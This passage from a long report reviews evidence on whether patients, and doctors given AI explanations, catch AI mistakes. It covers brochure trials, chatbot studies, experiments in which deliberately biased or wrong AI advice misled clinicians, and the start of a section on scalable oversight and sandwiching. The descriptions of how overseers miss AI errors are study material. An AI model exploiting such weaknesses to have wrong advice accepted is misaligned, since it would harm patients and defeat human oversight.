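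D-PRESCRIBE did better than EMPOWER, plausibly because the doctors now had the same information as the patients. This would have spared patients the awkwardness of bringing a brochure to a doctor who had never seen it. The improvement could also have come from the pharmacist, who knew the patients and invited them to book a consultation. We can't tell how much informing the doctors mattered, because no group in D-PRESCRIBE got the brochure without the fax.

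### Two mailings that changed little

STOP-FALLS did not repeat D-PRESCRIBE's success, which suggests that sending information to both patient and doctor is not enough. *Reducing Central Nervous System–Active Medications to Prevent Falls and Injuries* (Phelan, Williamson and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which was modeled on D-PRESCRIBE and covered 2,367 older patients on opioids, sedatives and other drugs that act on the brain. It ran in 18 clinics of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system. Patients got brochures by mail, and their doctors got a short message through the electronic record system with a link to the full evidence.

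At six months, 20% of sedative users had stopped taking the drugs, both in the clinics that sent the information and in those that didn't. The results favored the program at nine months, but the difference did not last. Serious falls did not decrease either. Over 18 months, 33% of the informed patients and 30% of the others needed medical care for a fall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

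Phelan and colleagues point out that the health system was already trying to reduce these prescriptions in other ways, such as updating its guideline on sedatives and using software that blocked doctors from prescribing opioids and benzodiazepines together. By 15 months, 46% of the sedative users who got no brochure had stopped anyway. The results for tricyclic antidepressants, which had no such campaign, support this explanation. Among patients taking them, 23% of those who were informed stopped, compared with 13% of the others. Informing patients directly may help most where nobody else is dealing with the problem.

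The other failed trial came closest to directly testing whether it helps to inform the patient as well as the expert. In *High-Risk Medications in Persons Living With Dementia*, Singh, Li and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 13,000 people with dementia in two US health plans to three groups. The plan mailed information about a risky drug to both the patient and the prescriber in the first group, only to the prescriber in the second, and to nobody in the third. Over the next six months, 76.7% of patients in the first group got the drug again, compared with 77.9% in the second and 77.5% in the third. Writing to the prescriber made no detectable difference, and neither did writing to the patient as well.

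Jerry Gurwitz, who led the research, was not surprised that busy doctors ignored the letters, which he said "arrive completely out of context". He said in UMass Chan Medical School's *UMass Chan study highlights challenges of reducing risky drugs in Alzheimer’s patients* (2024) that the team had hoped patients or their caregivers would bring the information to an appointment. He also noted that around one in five patients stopped the drug after the mailing, but the same proportion stopped without it.

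Dementia is an obvious reason for the difference from EMPOWER, which excluded people who seemed to have it. Milder memory problems appear to matter less. Martin and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Use of the EMPOWER brochure to deprescribe sedative-hypnotic drugs in older adults*, compared the 122 EMPOWER participants who had mild cognitive impairment with the 139 who did not. Of those with impairment, 32% stopped taking their sedatives, compared with 38% of those without. Knowledge improved about equally often in both groups. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference, but the patients with mild impairment were clearly able to use the brochure.

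Dementia can't explain the STOP-FALLS result, because that trial also excluded patients who had it. A better possible explanation is that EMPOWER's participants were volunteers. Pharmacies identified 2,716 people who might be eligible, and only 303 took part, after a letter, a phone call and an interview at home. STOP-FALLS included every eligible patient without asking. When Phelan and colleagues surveyed the recipients, only 473 replied. Fewer than a fifth of respondents on opioids agreed that they would start a conversation about cutting down, compared with 30% to 40% of those on the other drugs. Respondents were probably keener than the recipients who didn't reply.

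Zeraatkar and colleagues argue that volunteers are unlikely to distort the results of such trials much, since the control groups are volunteers too. Their argument holds for people who agree to join a study about medicines, whom EMPOWER's brochure did help, but the brochure may not help the other nine-tenths as much. A hospital that sends an AI explanation to every patient should probably expect results closer to those of STOP-FALLS. That comparison may be slightly too pessimistic, because people presumably pay more attention to information about a decision they face this week than to a letter about a pill they have taken for years.

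### The brochure as a website

The most recent trial moved EMPOWER online. In *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering*, Humphreys, Hagedorn and colleagues (2026) gave 82 US veterans access to a website with much the same content, including a schedule calculated from each person's dose. Another 79 veterans got no materials. Ten people in the website group stopped taking benzodiazepines, compared with two in the other group.

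Humphreys and colleagues call this a large effect because the odds of stopping were about five times higher. But the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 25, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The absolute gain was ten percentage points, less than half of EMPOWER's. Nearly nine in ten people who got the website did not stop. The difference in how many people cut their dose by at least a quarter was not statistically significant.

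Sleep, anxiety and quality of life did not differ between the groups. This eases the fear that patients would suffer without their pills, but it also means the veterans did not feel noticeably better. The review reached a similar conclusion about patient education in general, although its evidence on sleep and mental health came from a single trial.

| Trial | Recipients | Stopped with information | Stopped without it |
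|---|---|---|---|
| EMPOWER | Patients | 27% | 5% |
| EMPOWER online | Patients | 12% | 3% |
| D-PRESCRIBE (sedatives) | Patients, and doctors through pharmacists | 43% | 9% |
| STOP-FALLS (sedatives) | Patients and doctors | 20% | 20% |
| Dementia mailing | Patients and doctors | 23% | 23% |
| Dementia mailing | Doctors | 22% | 23% |

The figures for the dementia mailing are for patients who did not get the drug again within six months, which is not quite the same as stopping for good.

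### What lay readers can learn

These trials measure success by whether patients stop taking a drug, so a patient who reads about the risks and sensibly decides to keep taking her pills counts as a failure, even though she has also benefited. Researchers have to test what patients know to find out whether direct information leaves them better informed.

A well-designed page can teach people a surprising amount. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested a table showing how many people had each benefit and side effect with and without a drug. They randomly assigned members of the American public to receive drug advertisements with either the usual small print or this table in its place.

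In one experiment, 72% of the people who saw the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk it was meant to prevent, compared with 9% of those who saw the small print. In another, 68% of people with the box chose the much more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those without it. The choices were hypothetical, and a person with actual heartburn might follow her doctor's advice regardless of what she read in the box. Still, lay readers did quite well when somebody had already done the arithmetic and put the relevant numbers side by side, whereas most doctors badly misread the chance of disease after a positive test when they had to work it out from percentages.

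Decision aids do something similar for a wider range of choices. These leaflets, videos or websites set out the options for a treatment or test, with the likely results of each, and help the patient work out what matters to her. The Cochrane review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 studies with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests. They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values.

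This evidence is much stronger than any on sleeping pills, and it supports giving patients information for consent. It doesn't support leaving out the doctor, because most people use a decision aid alongside a consultation. Using one during the appointment added only about a minute and a half to its length.

Wording and practical advice may matter as well as numbers. Carole MacDonald's contraceptive booklet gave her the death rate from blood clots to the nearest thousand women, but she still didn't know that a clot could cause a stroke. Zeraatkar and colleagues describe a trial in which letters tailored to the patient seemed to work better than generic ones, though three tailored letters worked no better than one. A warning is also less useful if people don't know what to do about it. Another trial compared two packages about sleeping pills. The one that let people choose how fast to cut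 down and taught them techniques for sleeping without drugs seemed to do better than the one with a fixed schedule and a description of the risks.

### Asking a chatbot

All of this material was accurate, and experts had chosen what to include. Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms has to decide for herself which facts to mention and how much of the answer to believe.

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people assess medical problems with help from a language model in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used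 whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the same descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using those models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and choosing the right action less than 45% of the time.

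Some participants left out important symptoms, which a doctor would ask about. Huang and Grote illustrated this problem with their headache patient. The model gave other participants the right condition along with several wrong ones, but they didn't include the right one in their answer.

The models in the experiment are now well behind the best available, so the exact figures are out of date. But the gap was not mainly due to a lack of medical knowledge, at least for naming conditions, where 95% leaves little room for improvement. A newer model would help more if it asked for missing details and gave one clear recommendation instead of a list than if it only had more medical knowledge. The participants were also acting out an illness from a written description, and people with real chest pain might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse.

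People may trust a clear answer even when it is wrong. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people to judge answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and the rest from an AI system, whose answers physicians had sorted by accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell which answers were the AI system's. They rated its inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

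The drug facts box improved people's decisions because its numbers were right. If the numbers had been wrong, the same clear layout would presumably have misled people just as effectively. Clearer wording won't help a patient notice a medical mistake like the chatbot's approval of Paxlovid with verapamil, so giving explanations directly to the people affected has a serious weakness as a form of oversight.

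### Bad readers or bad explanations?

When lay people do poorly with AI explanations, the reason may be that the explanations are bad rather than that the subject is too hard for them. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026) looked at what developers produce when asked to explain an AI system to ordinary users.

The 194 participants were graduate students in a course on building machine-learning software, and most had already worked or done research in the field. They had about eight hours to explain a hypothetical device that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each wrote general documentation for the device and an explanation of an individual result. In the second of the two experiments, the instructions specified a handbook for the nurses or volunteers who would operate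 the device and a handout for the patient.

Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations would make little sense to anyone without expertise in machine learning. Nearly all of the first group's explanations of individual results included a picture of the eye with some areas highlighted, often with no description of what the highlighting meant. One participant printed a list of numbers showing how much each pixel in the top row of the image had contributed to the result. About a fifth of the explanations for patients used unexplained medical terms such as "neovascularization". Only four explanations of individual results were readable at an eighth-grade level, although the more detailed instructions required it.

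A few of the explanations were good. One contained the diagnosis ("Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition"), a sentence on what was happening in the eye, and strong advice to see a specialist. Most patients would want to know what the result means for them, and this explanation covered that.

The researchers also tested whether rules would help. The first 124 participants got different versions of a transparency policy, some a single sentence long and some with a detailed list of requirements. Which version they got made almost no difference. For the other 70, following the policy counted toward their grade. They complied with more of it and said more about how the device would be used, but their explanations were about as hard to understand as before. Some participants resented the task, including one who wrote that "Engineers should be spending more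 time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

This is a bad sign for laws like Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which requires clear and meaningful explanations but says little about how to write them. However, the students were doing a homework assignment and had no access to patients or doctors. A company selling a device could hire people who know how to write for the public. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves rather than testing them on patients, who might have understood more or less than expected.

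The experiment had no readers, so it can't show how much of the blame belongs to them. It does show that a trial of typical developer-written explanations would be a poor test of what lay people can understand. The drug facts box and the EMPOWER brochure are fairer tests, and lay readers did well with both. Bean's participants, however, often failed to use correct information that was in front of them. Better explanations would probably fix much of what goes wrong when people get the information directly, but not this failure or the trust in false answers that Shekar and colleagues found.

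EMPOWER also suggests who should write the explanations. Besides the geriatrician and the specialists who checked the content, a librarian reviewed the wording, and the team tested the brochure with older people before the trial. These readers suggested the pictures of shrinking pills, which let anyone follow the schedule whatever dose they took. Sending the brochure directly to patients worked because experts and patients had both helped prepare it before it was mailed.

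An AI system produces a new explanation for every patient, so nobody can check each one carefully. People could still write the parts that stay the same in advance, such as what information the system lacks and what to do if the result looks wrong. The hospital that flagged Yaojun as likely to suffer from fatigue because he is vegan could have a doctor write one sentence for all patients flagged for that reason: "This result assumes that your iron is low, so tell us if you have a condition that raises it."

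## Whether experts given explanations catch an AI system's mistakes

The FDA's exemption for decision-support software is based on the assumption that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation won't follow it automatically. Researchers have tested similar ideas on radiologists, dermatologists and hospital doctors, usually by mixing wrong advice in with the right and counting how often the doctors follow it. Explanations sometimes make doctors more accurate on average, mainly, it seems, because doctors accept more good advice. There is much less evidence that explanations lead them to reject more bad advice.

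### How the experiments work

In a common study design, experts judge cases alone, then with an AI system's advice, and then with the advice and an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians did this with images of melanomas and harmless moles. The explanation listed the features of melanoma the system had detected and outlined them on the image.

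Results from this design vary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI system's diagnosis alone, and the size of the gain did not depend on their experience. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions plus a map of the areas that had influenced the predictions. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

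Experts may also do better in later rounds because they've had more practice or more time to think. Other experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some experts to see explanations and others to see only the advice.

To find out whether experts catch errors, researchers have to include some wrong advice without telling them which advice it is. Three figures then matter:

- accuracy when the advice is right
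- accuracy when the advice is wrong
- the share of wrong advice that the experts accept, which measures overreliance

The last two can differ because a doctor may reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

Average accuracy can rise while error-catching gets worse. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor gets the following numbers of cases right:

| | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
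|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| With AI advice | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| With AI advice and an explanation | 85 | 2 | 87 |

With each step the doctor gets more cases right overall, but fewer of the ten that the system gets wrong. The change in her average is a weighted sum:

change in average = 0.9 × change when the AI is right + 0.1 × change when the AI is wrong

With a system this accurate, gaining one percentage point on the cases it gets right makes up for losing nine points on the others.

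Patients in this example are better off on average, so a hospital might accept the trade. But if the hospital is relying on the doctor as a safeguard, it should know that she now misses eight of the system's ten mistakes, which her average performance doesn't show.

Real results can show a similar but weaker pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average performance improved, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

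### Wrong advice about X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested how physicians respond to bad advice that comes without an explanation. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training and practice in reading such images. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all eight suggestions, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI system.

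Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% got both cases right. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and only 17% were right both times. Some of those who were wrong would have been wrong anyway, but it is unclear how many because nobody diagnosed the cases without advice.

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. A doctor who says she is skeptical of AI may therefore follow its advice as readily as a colleague's.

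*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped more. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Very experienced readers were the better check on wrong suggestions, but they still missed more than half of them, which is too many for a safety system to depend on them.

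Neither experiment included explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty system. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model's predictions for three of those six.

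Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted that anyone aged 80 or older probably had pneumonia. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colors the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
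|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The table shows the change from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73%. With the biased model, heatmaps appeared to raise accuracy by about two points, though this could have been due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps might help somewhat, but even the largest gain in that range is much smaller than the 11.3-point drop caused by the biased model.

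To catch the mistake, a clinician looking at a heatmap that highlights the bones has to realize that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, guess that the model is using it as a sign of age, and conclude that she should ignore the prediction. The heatmap gives her a clue but none of this reasoning. A sentence such as "This prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

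A more convenient explanation can lead experts to agree with an AI faster without helping them catch its mistakes. In 2022, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the others. When the advice was wrong, there was no real difference between the groups (24% and 26%). Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time considering the advice. Since every physician got an explanation, the experiment doesn't show whether either kind was better than none.

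The evidence on prescribing is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that explanations did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed an AI system's suggestions. It also cites an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. PETRUSHKA's users would face a worryingly similar situation if it recommended the wrong antidepressant.

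### Advice from language models

A heatmap leaves the doctor to work out what it means, whereas a language model can give its reasons in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. In their 2026 study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One had no AI, and the others received one of these from GPT-4:

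- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors.

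The study's figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time if it gave step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time if it gave only the diagnosis, so the reasoning made no difference. The reasoning seemed to make them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. They accepted these 94% of the time even when the reasoning was faulty, which suggests that many were not checking the steps very closely.

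GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave just a diagnosis (75%). Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases that all three versions got right or all three got wrong.

The ranked list did worst. Radiologists followed its top suggestion 80% of the time when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. The result casts doubt on the idea that a list makes doctors choose for themselves, and the FDA's old preference for several options may not have protected anyone. The three versions made mistakes on different patients, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

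Citations should be easier to check than reasoning, because the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

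The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The physicians had reason to use the citations to identify good answers. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting passage, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But a wrong answer with a plausible citation looks just like a right one. A passage may discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that would settle the question.

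These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been convinced by the answer first and then judged the citations generously. Still, a physician who reads the sources and asks whether they support the recommendation is doing almost exactly what the FDA's fourth criterion is meant to enable, and in this experiment doing so did not reliably protect physicians from CORA's mistakes.

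Training experts to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians with this training less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

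### The same explanations for lay people and doctors

The ideal way to compare the direct route with the expert route is to give lay people and professionals the same explanations and see who catches more mistakes. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came close, testing 623 members of the public and 153 primary-care doctors with the same four kinds of AI output. Everyone saw the system's prediction and its confidence in it, and three-quarters of the participants also got a heatmap, a set of similar images or a few sentences from a language model as an explanation.

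The lay participants judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI system classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the system's help.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
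| Similar images as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the system was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The language model's explanations still did better on average because the system was right five times out of six. If lay people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, these explanations would help them more than the bare prediction only if the system was right more than about 58% of the time.

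Averages also give every mistake equal weight, even though missing a melanoma can be fatal, while mistaking a harmless mole for one causes worry and unnecessary appointments. Most of the improvement came from recognizing harmless moles.

Wrong advice barely affected the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall". This is too generous, because the doctors had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in each picture without a list of options, and alone they got only 11.5% right with their first choice, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor who would have been wrong anyway accepts the system's wrong answer. The share of wrong advice that the doctors accepted would have been a better measure.

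Xu and colleagues knew the tasks were not comparable, so they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students were somewhat more likely to be "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI system was right. This is better evidence that expertise helps, but a student who ignores the system and makes her own mistake also counts as deferential. The measure therefore doesn't separate trust in the system from limited knowledge of dermatology.

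Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation. They gained about eight points less from the language model's explanations than from the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the explanations that, on average, helped lay people most gave doctors no clear benefit.

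In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people who had never tutored did the same task, making tutoring decisions with advice from an AI system. The novices accepted more wrong advice than the tutors, but they were more accurate overall because they also accepted more right advice. Written explanations made people more likely to accept the system's suggestions, whether correct or not.

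*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where novices tend to accept too much advice and experts too little. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

Expertise doesn't always work this way. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the more experienced clinicians followed the AI system more often, though there were only ten of them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. These figures measure overall benefit, and non-experts have more room to improve.

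*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) gave the same skin images and explanations to participants with and without medical training. Those with training scored 91%, and those without it scored 79%. But the score measured how well participants could use the explanations to classify images, which is a different skill from noticing that an explanation is wrong.

Experts probably catch more mistakes than lay people who see the same explanation. But all of these tasks tested professional knowledge, and none included the kind of error Aisha could have found in her mortgage application, where the system had the wrong facts about her. An experiment that planted mistakes of both kinds would be a fairer test of affected people, and could also show whether an expert and a patient catch more together than either does alone.

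### When the system is better than the doctor

In the invented example, the doctor with AI advice and an explanation got 87 cases right. The AI system alone would have got 90. Her work with the system can be broken down like this:

joint accuracy = AI accuracy + AI errors she corrects − correct AI answers she spoils

The doctor corrected two of the system's errors but overruled five of its correct answers, so the result is 90 + 2 − 5 = 87 correct answers. She improves on the system only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and this gets harder as the system improves. If the system is right 95 times out of 100, there are only five errors to find, and a doctor who finds all five still doesn't improve the total if she overrules one in 19 of the correct answers.

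*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Losses were typical of tasks that involved making a decision, as a doctor does when she accepts or rejects a diagnosis.

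In most recent medical studies, physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning. Chanda's physicians did no better than CORA. *AI Consilium* describes two trials, by Goh and colleagues (2025) and Everett and colleagues (2026), in which language models improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

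The gap in accuracy between AI systems and experts can now be very large. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

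If such a physician checked the system's diagnoses, and her mistakes were unrelated to the system's, she would know the right answer in 36% of the 17% of hard cases that it got wrong, or roughly six in every hundred hard cases. Even if she always knew when to trust herself, she would raise accuracy only from 83% to 89%. In practice, she would sometimes overrule the system when it was right. The cases the system gets wrong are probably also harder than average for her, though different things may make a case hard for each.

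There is some evidence that experts given explanations catch an AI system's mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than AI when a picture contained atypical symptoms or something unexpected, though AI did better when the signs of a disease were subtle. A specialist would presumably also do better in her own field than Microsoft's generalists.

Expertise matters in other ways too. In a simulated case, the computer supplies accurate symptoms and test results on request, but in a clinic, a patient may play down her drinking or a blood sample may be mislabeled. A doctor can catch these problems by examining the patient and asking again, even if she could never have reached the diagnosis before the system did. She can also tell when a correct diagnosis has led to a treatment the patient won't tolerate. If systems keep improving, these checks may become a better use of her time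 than diagnosing every patient again to see whether she agrees. The experiments show little about how well doctors do them, because the doctor and the system nearly always get the same facts.

### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who can catch an AI system's mistakes today may become worse at it if she uses AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

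A six-point drop in a few months is alarming, especially among experienced doctors. But the study did not randomly assign exposure to AI, so something else may have caused the drop, such as a change in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since the AI may have found growths that doctors would have missed.

The loss would matter for oversight even if the AI were always switched on. A doctor who has stopped searching the bowel wall for herself is less likely to notice a growth that the system hasn't highlighted. The loss could also go unnoticed for a long time, because her results would look fine until the system failed.

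*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. Doctors who use a system for years may therefore learn less about its weaknesses than one would hope.

### Ways to improve checking

These results may partly reflect bad explanations, particularly the heatmaps. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system should warn the doctor when its search found little evidence, and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. Both changes would address the failure they observed. But the system would have to judge its own sources correctly, and a wrong answer labeled "proved" would be more dangerous than one with an ordinary citation.

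Developers also need to test explanations on answers the AI got wrong, instead of asking people whether they like the explanations. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 118 non-experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than the alternatives. That is encouraging for patients who want to know why they got a result, but people could be just as happy with a clear explanation of a wrong result.

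Another proposal is for doctors to make up their own minds before they see the AI system's advice. Xu and colleagues recommend this because people tended to defer more when they saw the advice first. Among doctors who saw a language model's explanation, the share who were right only when the system was right was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy for doctors or lay people.

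Committing to an answer first doesn't always stop doctors from following bad advice. Chanda's physicians all did so, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The stubbornness that helps a doctor resist bad advice may also stop her from using good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them early, but did little once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Diagnosing first at least keeps doctors in practice, which may be the better argument for it.

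Showing the system's uncertainty seems more promising. Gaube and colleagues found that physicians often followed bad advice but were less confident when they got a diagnosis wrong. A warning from the system might be enough to make a doubtful doctor look again. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The paper describes plans to add uncertainty signals because the clinicians' confidence did not track the system's accuracy.

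A confidence figure is useful only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. Suppose the system with ten errors in 100 cases marks 20 cases as uncertain, and eight of the errors are among them. The doctor can then concentrate on those 20 patients. The system could also decline to answer in those cases, so she would have no wrong answer to agree with. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* suggests that this might make experts more willing to accept the answers the system does give. That would help with most of the remaining 80 patients, but the doctor would have even less reason to question the two errors among them.

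## Experiments on overseers who know less than the AI system

A doctor can catch more of an AI system's mistakes than her patient would and still miss most of them. On hard cases she may be a weak overseer, meaning a human or model that judges a system but knows less about the task than the system does. Whether she is one depends on the system and the task. A cardiologist may know more than a program that reads heart traces but less than one that picks drugs for a rare cancer. She can also become a weak overseer in her own field if the program that reads heart traces improves enough to overtake her.

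Comparing a doctor with her patient doesn't show whether she oversees the AI system well enough. To find out, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the overseer but have known answers. Most such experiments come from research on scalable oversight, and they use law questions, programming problems and puzzles more often than medical cases.

The field aims to help people judge systems more capable than they are. It also has an older aim, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to 2016, of making the most of limited human supervision. Both aims can matter in a hospital, where doctors may lack time as well as knowledge. The paper adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so nearly everything known about them comes from experiments.

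### How to test a judge who doesn't know the answer

Researchers usually test oversight methods with a design called sandwiching. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that researchers can't easily measure whether a method raises people to a superhuman level, so they test whether it raises non-experts to the level of experts. A non-expert uses the method to judge a model's answers, and experts supply the correct answers or grade the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close non-experts come to what experts would have achieved.

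The non-expert in these tests can represent a patient using a medical system today, or a doctor using a future system that knows more than she does. The second comparison is weaker, because the doctor would still know how to read a study and what to ask, skills that a layperson answering questions about surgery lacks.

Researchers mostly compare three set-ups:

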